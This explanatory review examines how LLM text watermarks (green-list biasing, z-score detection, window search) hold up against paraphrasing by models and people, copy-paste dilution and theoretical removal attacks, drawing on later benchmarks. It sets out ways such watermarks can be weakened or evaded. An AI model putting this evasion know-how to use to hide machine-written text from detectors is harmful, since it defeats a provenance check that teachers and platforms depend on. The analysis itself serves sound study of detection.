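# Do Watermarks in AI-Generated Text Survive Paraphrasing? Kirchenbauer et al., "On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models"

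## How the watermark is written into text and detected

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* is a paper by John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and eight co-authors about text watermarks, statistical patterns that a language model leaves in its output and that a program can measure though a reader will not notice them. The authors posted it in June 2023 and presented the final version in May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They asked whether a detector can still find the pattern after a person or another model has rewritten the text, or after someone has pasted pieces of it into a longer human document. They found that rewriting weakens the pattern but seldom erases it, because a paraphrase tends to keep scraps of the original wording, so that detection comes down to how much text there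 is to examine. For passages that human writers had tried hard to disguise, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.)

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in January 2023, five months before the second paper. They tested it mostly on unedited output from a small open model, OPT-1.3B, using about 500 passages of 200 tokens for each setting. In their one experimental attack, another small model, T5-Large, replaced words one at a time up to a fixed limit. They dismissed paraphrasing by hand as too laborious to be a threat. They also assumed that any model an attacker used for rewriting would be weaker than the marked one, since someone with an equally strong unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one. This reasoning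 overlooks students and copywriters who edit drafts for ordinary reasons, as well as people determined to rewrite the text by hand, and the second paper considers both cases.

### Green lists

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: token k, with score lₖ, gets probability exp(lₖ) / Σ exp(lᵢ). The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark acts between the scoring and the draw:

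1. The program combines the last few tokens with a secret number, the key, and computes from them a seed for a random number generator. The number of preceding tokens that go into the seed is the context width, h.
2. From that seed the generator draws a "green list", a random share γ of the vocabulary. All other tokens are red.
3. The program adds a constant δ, the bias, to the score of every green token.
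4. The softmax turns the altered scores into probabilities and the model draws a token as usual.

The preceding tokens are different at the next position, so the generator draws a new list, and a word that is green in one sentence may well be red in the next.

Adding δ to the scores of the green tokens multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ. For example, if γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and the model has no strong preference at a position, the bias raises the green tokens' share of the probability from 25% to about 71%. Raising δ or shrinking the green list strengthens the watermark but also pushes the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen.

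Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a cruder rule that banned red tokens outright. After a word like "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", but with half the vocabulary on the red list, the ban would forbid it half the time. A bias toward green tokens still allows the obvious word and mainly affects the choice where the model has several good options.

In the January experiments the context width h was 1, so a single preceding token determined the colours. Someone who collects enough output from such a model can tabulate which tokens follow a given token unusually often, and so recover parts of the green lists without the key. A wider context makes this infeasible, because each additional token multiplies the number of lists by the size of the vocabulary. But under the simplest seeding rule, changing one word scrambles the colours of the next h tokens, so a wider context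 also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing.

### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the detector repeats the first two steps, recomputing the green list at each position and checking whether the token there is on it. This requires the key but not the model or the prompt, so it takes little compute. A company can publish the detector, or keep the key private and offer detection as a service. A service has to limit queries, because an attacker could otherwise submit slight variants of a text until one went undetected.

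The detector needs the model's tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens, because the colours belong to tokens and different models cut the same text differently. For example, Qwen2.5 treats "watermark" as one token, while TinyLlama splits it into three. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) ran the green-list detector with the wrong tokenizers, and the share of marked texts it caught fell from 99.6% to under 2%, at a setting where it also flags 1% of human texts. This matters now that several companies mark their models' text, because the person checking an essay often doesn't know which model might have written it.

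A human writer knows nothing of the lists and will hit green tokens at a rate of about γ. The detector therefore compares the number of green tokens it finds, g, with the number that chance would give in a text of T tokens, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of a chance count:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. The table compares a strongly marked text with weakly marked texts of two lengths. The last column uses the normal approximation to give the probability that an unmarked text of the same length would contain at least as many green tokens.

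| Text | Green by chance | Green found | z | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mark, 200 tokens | 50 | 100 (50%) | 8.2 | under 1 in a trillion |
| Weak mark, 200 tokens | 50 | 65 (32.5%) | 2.4 | about 1 in 140 |
| Weak mark, 600 tokens | 150 | 195 (32.5%) | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |

The two weak texts have the same share of green tokens, but tripling the length multiplies z by √3, because the excess of green tokens over chance grows in proportion to T while the standard deviation grows only with √T. The second paper's optimistic conclusions about long texts all depend on this arithmetic.

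### False alarms, misses and AUC

Whoever runs the detector must choose a threshold score. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score above it, and the detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. In the January paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used z = 4, which gives about 3 false positives per 100,000 human-written texts if scores follow a normal distribution. A threshold this strict makes sense if flagging a text can lead to an accusation of cheating.

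Researchers also report the AUC, a single number that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it can be badly misleading about how well a detector will work in practice. If each token in the weakly marked 200-token text from the table is green with probability 32.5%, texts of this kind score higher than human texts about 95% of the time, an AUC of 0.95. But their scores cluster around 2.4, and only about 8% of them exceed a threshold of 4. At 600 tokens the AUC is above 0.99, yet the detector still misses about four in ten of the watermarked texts at that threshold.

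The same gap appears in real measurements. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues used T5-Large to replace up to a tenth of the words in marked passages, the AUC fell by only 0.01, but the detection rate fell from 98.4% to 81.9% at z = 4 and from 97.7% to 57.7% at z = 5. Wang and Li report a similar case for SimMark, which marks whole sentences instead of tokens. In one of their tests, it had an AUC of 0.97 but caught only 62% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The gap matters here because much of the evidence in the reliability paper is reported as AUC.

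### Predictable text carries little signal

The bias has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If the model gives a red token a 99% probability, then with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 it will still write that token about 97% of the time. Text made up of such positions ends up with roughly as many green tokens as chance would produce, even though the model adds δ throughout. Entropy is low at these positions and high where many tokens are plausible. Well-known quotations have low entropy, and so does program code, because syntax dictates so much of it.

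For the January paper Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined a version of entropy suited to the problem, the "spike entropy" S = Σ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ), where pₖ is the unbiased probability of token k and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is close to 1 when the probability spreads thinly over many tokens and shrinks as it piles up on one. They proved that a marked text whose average spike entropy is S will contain, on average, at least

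γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

green tokens, where α = e^δ. With γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and T = 200, their passages had an average S of 0.807, for which the formula guarantees about 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5, comfortably over the 128 or so that z = 4 requires.

The detector missed only predictable passages, those with low spike entropy. It caught 98.4% of the set of about 500, including all 375 whose spike entropy was above the lowest quarter. In one of the failures, the model had reproduced a quotation from a local sports report almost word for word, and the passage scored −1.1. It is hard to see how any watermark could handle this case, since the words were originally a human's.

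Short factual answers have the same problem, and their length makes it worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had two chat models answer 1,000 trivia questions with the watermark switched on. The average z-score was between 0.5 and 1.3, depending on the model and the seeding rule, compared with roughly −0.07 for unmarked answers. Scores that low can't support an accusation. Among the kinds of text they compared, code from GitHub gave the lowest scores for all three models they tried. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, had the weakest watermark of the three on every kind of text, which fits the idea that tuning a model for chat makes its wording more predictable. A statement such as "detectable after 800 tokens" therefore applies to the model and kind of prose tested, and detection in code will probably require more text.

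### Repeated phrases and the false positive rate

The z-score formula treats every token as a separate toss of a coin that comes up green with probability γ. Repetition breaks this assumption. A token's colour depends only on the key, the token and the few tokens before it, so a phrase gets the same colours each time it occurs. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", then a human-written profile that uses the full name thirty times contains thirty green tokens that the formula counts as separate tosses, when they should count as one.

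Early tests were too small to show how much this matters. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work, including both papers by the Kirchenbauer team, had checked false positives on only around 500 unmarked texts. *TANGO* (2026), which adapts watermarking to a different family of language models, reports that zero false alarms in 500 texts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.74%. That is over two hundred times the rate that z > 4 is supposed to guarantee.

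Fernandez and colleagues scored 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens under each of ten keys. The observed false positive rates were well above the theoretical ones. One false positive was a stub about a genus of insects, which consisted of a single sentence followed by a long run of identical formatting tokens. The detector calculated a probability of 10⁻²¹ that the stub's score would arise by chance.

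As a remedy, the January paper had suggested counting each repeated phrase only once, so that later occurrences add nothing to g or T. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the effect of this for the reliability paper. On the normal curve, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a threshold of 3.09, but short texts needed a threshold closer to 4. As the texts grew longer, the threshold settled at about 3.09 when each repeated phrase was counted once, but stayed too high with the plain count. Repetition inflates scores at any length, and the normal curve also fits poorly when a text has few tokens. Fernandez and colleagues corrected the poor fit by replacing the normal curve with the exact binomial distribution. With both corrections, the measured false positive rates matched the theoretical ones for every context width above zero.

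Later work has mostly supported this. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) compares green-token counts directly with the normal curve and finds close agreement in both marked and unmarked text, with small deviations in the tails. Because a strict threshold sits in the tails, large samples are still better evidence than the curve. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a false positive check on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. The reliability paper gives a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for its 800-token result, but that rate was not checked on a sample of this kind. A few hundred human texts are too few to measure such a rare error, so the rate has to come from the curve. This is reasonable as long as the detector counts each phrase only once.

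## Why a paraphrase weakens the watermark without erasing it

Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect the watermark to outlast paraphrasing because of a short argument with two premises:

1. A rewriter who does not know the key can remove the mark completely only by reusing none of the short token sequences in the original.
2. Given enough text, a detector will find any bias toward green tokens that remains.

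If both hold, paraphrasing raises the amount of text a detector needs but doesn't defeat detection.

Under the seeding rule, a token's colour depends on the h tokens before it. Wherever h + 1 tokens in a row survive the paraphrase, the last one therefore keeps its colour, along with any bias toward green from the original generation. Every other token is green with probability γ, because the rewriter cannot see the lists. Someone without the key can't pick out the green tokens and replace only those, so they can only dilute the watermark, and most people who rewrite a passage keep its names, its technical terms and a fair number of its phrases.

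Some of the fragments that survive paraphrasing carry less of the watermark signal than they seem to. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point to long words, which often consist of several tokens and so preserve a short token sequence intact. But once a model has written the first token of a long surname, the rest are nearly certain, so the watermark's bias will have had little effect on them. A phrase that the model chose from several good options carries much more of the signal.

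The argument also assumes that the rewriter knows the text has a watermark but does not know the key, the green share or the context width. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this the black-box setting and limit their conclusions to it. Removing the watermark is much easier for someone who knows the key or has seen enough of the model's output to infer the green lists.

### How much text a weakened mark needs

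Suppose that after rewriting each token is green at a rate of γ(1 + ε) instead of γ. The number ε is the surviving bias, and a text of T tokens then contains γ(1 + ε)T green tokens on average. Putting this count into the z-score formula gives

z = γεT / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = ε√(γT / (1 − γ))

and solving for T gives

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, this comes to 48/ε². Halving the surviving bias quadruples the text required.

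| Surviving bias ε | Share of green tokens | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Tokens to catch 95% of such texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48 | about 105 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 300 | about 630 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 1,200 | about 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 4,800 | about 9,700 |

The formula gives the length at which the average text reaches the threshold, so about half of the texts of that length still fall short. The last column adds a margin for this variation, which roughly doubles the length if the colours are treated as independent. The paper's figure of 800 tokens for passages rewritten by people is also an average. With γ = 0.25 and the paper's false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4.3, 800 tokens implies a surviving bias of about 0.26. A text with that bias has 31 or 32 green tokens in every hundred, compared with 25 expected by chance.

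The surviving bias, ε, is the original bias multiplied by the fraction of positions that keep their colour. A text that was half green before paraphrasing has an original bias of 1, so if 40% of its positions survive, ε is 0.4 and the average text needs 300 tokens to be detected instead of 48. If the original bias were twice as large, the watermark would be detectable in a quarter as many tokens after the same paraphrase.

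### Context width and the choice of hash

How many positions survive depends on the context width h. Suppose a rewriter replaces a random quarter of the tokens and leaves the others where they are. Under the simplest seeding rule, a position keeps its colour only if its token and the h tokens before it all stay, which happens with probability 0.75^(h+1). That is about 56% at h = 1 and about 24% at h = 4. A text that began half green then needs about 150 tokens to reach an average z of 4 at h = 1, and about 850 at h = 4.

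These percentages are approximate and do not come from the paper. Real edits cluster, and clustered edits spoil fewer positions than the same number of scattered ones. Replacing one block of 25 tokens in the middle of a 100-token passage spoils only 26 positions at h = 1 and 29 at h = 4.

To soften the trade-off between secrecy and durability, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried changing the hash, the function that turns the context and the key into a seed. They compared three:

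- The additive hash sums the numbers that stand for the context tokens and scrambles the sum with the key. The order of the context tokens makes no difference, but replacing or deleting any one of them changes the seed.
- The skip hash uses only the token h places back. Replacing the tokens in between does no harm. Inserting or deleting one does, because a different token then sits h places back.
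- The minimum hash scrambles each context token separately with the key and takes the smallest result. One token decides the seed, and the others can change places or disappear without affecting it. If two of four context tokens go missing, there is an even chance that the seed stays the same.

If a quarter of the tokens change at random and h = 4, a similar approximation suggests that about 56% of positions survive under the skip hash, 48% under the minimum hash, and 24% under the additive hash. The minimum hash does a little worse than the skip hash here because a replacement token may produce a smaller number than the one that decided the seed.

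Most of the paper's experiments use either LeftHash or SelfHash. LeftHash is the January design, with h = 1. SelfHash has h = 4, uses the minimum hash and also includes the candidate token in the seed, so each candidate gets its own green list and receives the bias only if it is on that list. Checking the whole vocabulary this way would be slow, so the program checks only the 40 highest-scoring candidates, since the bias would rarely make any of the others a likely choice.

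When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the watermarked text, widening the context hurt detection much more under the additive hash than under the other two hashes. The minimum hash, however, made the wording less varied. But at a context width of h = 4, SelfHash produced text about as varied as LeftHash did, and its watermark remained easier to detect.

### Could a paraphraser leave no trace?

Nothing in the argument rules out a paraphraser that keeps the meaning of a passage and none of its wording. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out what such a paraphraser would do to any detector at all. Their result uses the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of text give to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text.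 They proved that no detector can tell two sources apart with an AUC above

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

so a TV of 0.2 caps the AUC at 0.68.

For paraphrasing, the total variation distance (TV) measures how much the versions of a passage that a machine might produce differ from those that people might write. The share of machine versions that a detector flags can exceed the share of human versions it flags by at most the TV. If the detector flags 1% of the human versions and the TV is 0.2, it catches no more than 21% of the machine paraphrases, however well the watermark is designed.

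Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not dispute the mathematical argument that a good enough paraphraser could erase a watermark, but they replied that no one had yet demonstrated one. Even GPT-3.5 had failed to remove the watermark from text by LLaMA-7B, a weaker model. They also argued that watermarks would still work if models came to write exactly as people do, because most prompts have many good answers (two mathematicians will write up the same proof in different words) and a watermark only has to steer the model toward some of them.

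They added that detection depends less on how far apart two sources are than on knowing a rule that separates them. A model that always uses the same random seed gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas human answers vary, but an outsider who doesn't know the seed can't use that difference to detect its text. Sadasivan and colleagues countered that for any detector that runs in reasonable time, such pseudorandom output is practically the same as random output, so their limit still holds with a negligible correction. This is a good answer for detectors without a key, but a watermark detector has the key. Sadasivan and colleagues also accept that watermarked text can be far from human text, and when it is, their limit rules out very little until someone paraphrases the text.

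How the limit applies to paraphrases depends on who writes the human versions. If people rewrite the marked passage while looking at it, they will also keep short sequences from it, and the detector will flag many of their versions. A small TV is then compatible with a high detection rate for both people and machines. The limit restricts detection only if the human versions come from writers who never saw the passage. A paraphraser that matched those writers would share no more short sequences with the original than would occur by chance, which is the condition Kirchenbauer and colleagues set for complete removal. The two groups therefore agree on what complete removal requires but disagree about whether any paraphraser can achieve it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues limited their 2023 claim to "the paraphrasers that exist today".

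Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, in *Watermarks in the Sand*, made the rewriter's task easier by dropping the requirement to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hand in an essay has no need for a paraphrase of one particular essay, since any other that would earn the same grade will do. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it withstands only a specified set of changes. Strong watermarks are impossible, they proved, under two assumptions:

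- The attacker can judge how good a text is as an answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and after a feasible number of them the text no longer depends on where it started. Mathematicians call this second property rapid mixing.

A text that no longer depends on the marked original doesn't depend on the key either, so a detector with a low false positive rate will rarely flag it. The proof covers every watermark, including those with a secret key, and the attacker's model may be weaker than the marked one.

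Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption about judging quality by arguing that checking an answer is generally no harder than writing it. They also note, in defense of the assumption about changes, that a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for changes or for a watermark. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Neither assumption held very well when Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested them in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). To test for mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the text had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B got 98.8% of 4,555 cases right, and two other models resolved the 53 it missed. To test whether quality could be judged automatically, they collected human verdicts on 795 altered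 texts. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o they had trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77%, where 100% would mean perfect agreement with people. Attacks of this kind on three watermarks, including the green-list one, succeeded 26% of the time, or about 10% when counting only those where people confirmed that the quality was intact.

The first of these tests is weaker evidence about watermarks than it seems. Subject matter and the order of points can reveal where a text came from long after every short token sequence has changed, but only those sequences carry the green-list mark. The test is evidence against the mixing assumption, and so against applying the theorem directly, but a watermark could disappear well before a text has mixed. The low success rates are better evidence that removal was hard in practice, though they reflect the editing models and quality judges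 of 2025.

### Does enough text always settle it?

The claim that enough text will expose any bias has firmer support. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, began with the same TV limit and observed that it applies to a single sample. If a detector has n independent samples from one source, such as many posts from one social media account, the distance between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Where a single sample has a TV of δ, the number of samples required is on the order of

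(1/δ²) · log(1 / (1 − AUC))

so any δ above zero is enough in the end.

The square in this expression is the same as the one in the text-length formula. For the colour of a single token, the total variation distance between marked and unmarked text is γε. With γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, that is 0.05, so no detector could get an AUC above 0.55 from one token. But the green count over 1,200 tokens gives an AUC above 0.99. The pessimistic and optimistic theorems are therefore compatible, as long as each additional token adds new evidence.

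Sadasivan and colleagues objected to this condition because sentences in a document depend on one another, and a teacher can't ask a student for several essays in order to check one. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues shows that detection remains possible with dependent samples, though the number needed grows with the strength of the dependence. The objection is also weaker for watermarks than for other detectors, because the samples are the colours of tokens, which the key makes nearly independent as long as the detector counts each repeated phrase once. A watermark detector also doesn't need to know how likely a human or a machine would be to write a given text, unlike the ideal detector in the theorem.

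However, with a surviving bias of 0.1, the average score reaches 4 only at 4,800 tokens, or very roughly 3,600 English words, which is longer than most student essays and nearly all reviews and emails. In a 400-token text, the surviving bias has to be about 0.35 for the average score to reach 4.

The claim also depends on the bias staying the same as the text gets longer. Since z is proportional to ε√T, the score stays flat if the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and falls toward zero if the bias shrinks faster. This calculation covers only the green count, and a different test might do better.

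*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, October 2026) shows that no test can reliably detect textGrain, a newer watermark, when too little of it survives editing. In the paper's model of an edited text with n tokens, each position keeps its mark with a certain probability and is otherwise independent of the key. The surviving fraction shrinks as n grows, while the predictability of the text and the entropy budget, which limits how much of the model's randomness the key may control, stay fixed. If the fraction shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a simple sum of token scores detects the mark with errors that tend to zero. At exactly 1/√n, no test can bring its errors to zero. If the fraction shrinks faster, every test ends up no better than guessing.

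The square root appears because the surviving marked tokens have to stand out against chance variation in the count, which grows as √n. For n = 400, √n is 20 tokens, or 5% of the text; for n = 10,000, it is 100 tokens, or 1%. These figures only illustrate the rate, since working thresholds depend on the strength of the watermark and the errors one will accept.

*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) gives an earlier watermark the same square-root boundary as textGrain when predictability stays fixed. The boundaries differ when text becomes more predictable. If the model's uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−1/4), the earlier watermark remains detectable as long as the surviving fraction shrinks more slowly than n^(−3/8), while textGrain remains detectable only if that fraction shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4).

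Ordinary paraphrasing probably stays within these limits. Someone who rewrites a report sentence by sentence changes about as much on page ten as on page one, so the surviving fraction should not fall as the report gets longer. The fraction falls if someone pastes a single marked paragraph into increasingly long human documents, because the paragraph's share is then proportional to 1/n. But the theorem assumes that the surviving tokens are scattered through the document, and those in a pasted paragraph are all in one place, so a detector may still be able to find the paragraph by looking for a stretch with an unusually high proportion of green tokens.

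## What the tests with machines and human writers found

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran most of their tests on LLaMA-7B, a small open model, with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a context width of 1. The model continued the openings of web pages, and the researchers used the rest of each page, written by humans, as the unmarked text. Nearly every result is based on more than 500 texts of each kind.

### Rewriting by machine

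Kirchenbauer et al. used two models to rewrite the texts: GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model that Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues had trained specifically to paraphrase. Dipper has separate settings for how much to reword and how much to reorder, and the team set both to 40%, a moderate level. GPT-3.5 tended to summarize the texts, whichever prompt the team tried. It shortened 600-token texts to about 300 tokens on average, while Dipper shortened them to about 500.

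Before rewriting, the AUC was above 0.999. Rewriting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts that started at 600. The paper summarizes the second result as an AUC above 0.9 "with T = 600 tokens", but for GPT-3.5 that length describes the original better than the rewrite. A chart of AUC against the number of tokens read passes 0.9 by 600 tokens, but few of the GPT-3.5 rewrites were that long, and those that were may have kept more of the original wording.

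An AUC of 0.9 can correspond to very different detection rates. If the scores of human and rewritten texts followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 10% of rewritten texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would catch about 46% if the rewritten texts' scores were spread twice as widely as the human texts' scores.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, measured detection rates directly. Their test platform, WaterPark, applies the same edits to text marked with many different watermarks, including the green-list scheme with the same γ and δ. The table shows the share of marked texts that the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. The percentage after "Dipper" is the share of the wording that Dipper was set to change, without reordering.

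| Model and text | Unedited | Dipper, 20% | Dipper, 40% | Translated to French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, web text | 99.2% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 chat model, web text | 89.6% | 53.6% | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, summaries of research papers | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |

On OPT, the oldest of the three models, the watermark survived about as well as the 2023 paper suggests it should. On the two newer models, the detector missed more than half of the texts after paraphrasing with the stronger Dipper setting. Llama 3's watermark was weaker to begin with, probably because the model's next word is more predictable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is for a model, was about 6 on a sample of Wikipedia, compared with 12 for OPT. The Qwen figures are less reliable. Several of them (22.2%, 66.7% and, for other edits, 83.3% and 94.4%)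 are exact multiples of one eighteenth, which may mean that they are based on few texts.

Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase, once each, 100 texts that the detector had caught. The detection rate fell below 30% for this watermark and every other one they tried. This may well be consistent with the GPT-3.5 result. Under the equal-width assumption, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of about 20% at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.9 to about 30%. The newer tests don't show whether detection would recover with longer texts. Liang and colleagues varied the length only for unedited text, and only up to 200 tokens.

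A watermark with one fixed green list for every position did better in the same tests, and was still detected in 87.7% of the Qwen texts after the stronger Dipper setting. A fixed list amounts to a context width of zero, which makes the watermark harder to damage by editing but the list easier to infer from the output. SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, did about as well as the green-list scheme, at 49.8%. Using a detector that gives more weight to tokens at unpredictable positions raised the green-list figure from 48.5% to 57.3% without changing how the model writes.

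### Code and legal text

Code had the weakest watermark before rewriting and remained among the hardest material to detect afterward. Legal documents also scored low, with z-scores below 8, while medical abstracts and patents reached 8 to 10. The team suspected the formatting, since legal files are full of special characters and fixed spacing that the model has to reproduce. They are inconsistent about how rewriting affected legal text. In an appendix, they report lower detectability after rewriting, then describe legal text as about as detectable as news.

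Liang and colleagues found a smaller gap in unedited text from Qwen2.5-14B. The detector caught 93.4% of answers to legal questions and 99.2% of ordinary web text. It caught 92.6% of answers to general questions, so the question-and-answer format seems to matter more here than the legal subject matter.

For code, newer models have if anything made the problem worse. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite short Python functions with a watermark switched on, then ran each function to see whether it still worked. Of the several watermarks they tested, Gumbel-max did best. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key to decide the random draw. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at least 90% of the functions still worked, but the detector caught practically none of them at a false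 positive rate of 0.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter model at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, the detector caught 29% of the working functions, but only 71% of the functions worked. As watermark strength increased, correctness fell faster with the green-list watermark than with Gumbel-max. The functions averaged between 80 and 180 tokens, so a watermark might be easier to detect in a whole program, which would have more tokens.

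### Marked passages inside human documents

In the copy-paste test, Kirchenbauer et al. placed unedited pieces of watermarked text inside a human-written document. If 10% of a 1,000-token document is watermarked and that text is split into three pieces, each piece is about 33 tokens long. The surrounding human text dilutes the excess of green tokens.

For this test, the paper gives two incompatible AUC figures for a 600-token passage with 150 marked tokens (25%). The introduction reports an AUC above 0.95, while the results section reports one below 0.85, and below 0.7 at 200 tokens.

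The z-score formula supports the figures in the introduction. If half the tokens in the marked pieces are green, a 600-token document with 150 marked tokens (25%) scores about 3.5 higher on average, which gives an AUC of about 0.99. If only 10% of the document is marked, the score rises by 1.4 and the AUC is about 0.84. At 200 tokens, the calculated AUC is 0.93 with 25% marked and 0.72 with 10% marked. The lower pair of reported figures therefore looks like results for 10% mislabelled as 25%. The caption of the chart they come from also uses a 10% document as its example. This explanation is only a guess, but it would reconcile the two passages.

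Dilution is a problem of counting over the whole document, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed a detector called WinMax to avoid it. It considers every possible stretch of the text, from any token i to any later token j, and reports the highest z-score it finds:

z = max over i < j of (g − γ(j − i)) / √(γ(1 − γ)(j − i))

Here g is the number of green tokens in the stretch. Because WinMax searches so many stretches, it will find something suspicious in almost any text. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row score 4.2, and a human-written document of 1,000 tokens will contain such a run about one time in six. The usual threshold of 4 is too low for WinMax, so the team set the threshold by running it on unmarked text.

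On short texts, WinMax was worse than the plain count at separating watermarked from human writing, so it will raise more false alarms at a given detection rate. The two detectors performed about equally on most mixtures of watermarked and human text, but WinMax was clearly better when only a tenth of the document was watermarked. A third detector, which looked for unusually long runs of green tokens, brought no improvement.

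Later work supports the need for this kind of search. When Liang and colleagues hid a single block of marked OPT text in a human document, the detector caught 12.6% of the documents that were a quarter marked and 3.4% of those that were a tenth marked. *TextSeal*, which builds on Gumbel-max, credits the 2023 paper for its window search but uses far less computation. It tries only windows of 64 tokens, 128, 256 and so on, each overlapping the next by half. A 12,000-token document requires about 750 windows, compared with about 72 million stretches in a full search. The detector then corrects the result for the number of windows it tried.

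*TextSeal* tested a block of 400 watermarked tokens placed inside Wikipedia text. In documents longer than about 4,000 tokens, counting over the whole document no longer detected the watermark, even at the 1% significance level. The window search still detected it at 12,000 tokens, where its result had less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of occurring by chance. The search also worked when the 400 tokens were split into three pieces within an 8,000-token document, but it performed worse with five pieces of 80 tokens each. These tests used a different watermark and a recent model, Qwen 3.5-27B, so the advantage of searching by window doesn't depend on green lists or on the models of 2023.

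### Rewriting by people

The 800-token figure comes from a study with 14 computer science graduate students, both native and non-native English speakers. Each received watermarked answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their instructions were to make the watermark undetectable while keeping the meaning and length of each answer. They had about ten minutes per answer in a single 90-minute session, and could use a dictionary or thesaurus but no AI tools. Everyone got dinner, and the three who were best at removing the watermark each won a $100 gift card.

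The students preserved the meaning well, according to an automatic measure of similarity, and weakened the watermark more than GPT-3.5 or Dipper had. Their average score still crossed the detection threshold after about 800 tokens. Two of them left enough of the watermark that 250 tokens were enough to detect it. One strong writer's score never crossed the threshold, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute to too little text. They may be right, but the result would have looked the same if the writer had removed the watermark completely.

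Several choices in the design make 800 tokens a favourable figure for the watermark:

- The answers came from Vicuna, which takes a weaker mark than LLaMA, so the team doubled the bias to δ = 4.
- From 2,758 questions they kept 60, and only where the marked answer already had a z-score above 9. They reasoned that a weak mark would leave the writers nothing to remove. That makes sense for testing whether people can remove a watermark, but it says less about how much text a detector needs in everyday use. If the same rewriting had started from half the bias, detection would have taken about 3,200 tokens.
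- The scores pool everything a writer submitted. The original answers were meant to run to 200 or 300 words, so 800 tokens amounts to two or three rewritten answers by the same person. One rewritten answer of 300 tokens would score about 2.4 at the same rate, too low to flag.

The pooled figure of 800 tokens is much better suited to many texts from one person, such as the posts of a single account, than to one short essay checked by a teacher. The abstract also gives this figure for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but the appendix bases it on a threshold of z = 4, which allows about 3 in 100,000. The stricter rate would require roughly 100 more tokens.

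The human writers in the study knew about the watermark and were competing to remove it, which made the test harder in one respect than ordinary editing. Someone who only tidies up a chatbot's draft will probably leave more of the watermark intact.

The stronger bias also lowered the quality of the text enough for readers to notice. Nine other students compared marked and unmarked answers to the same questions and preferred the unmarked one in 109 of 177 ratings (61.6%). If the watermark made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 400 tries. This result applies to δ = 4, not the δ = 2 used in the machine tests, so the paper's best evidence that the watermark survives human paraphrasing comes from a setting that visibly lowered quality.

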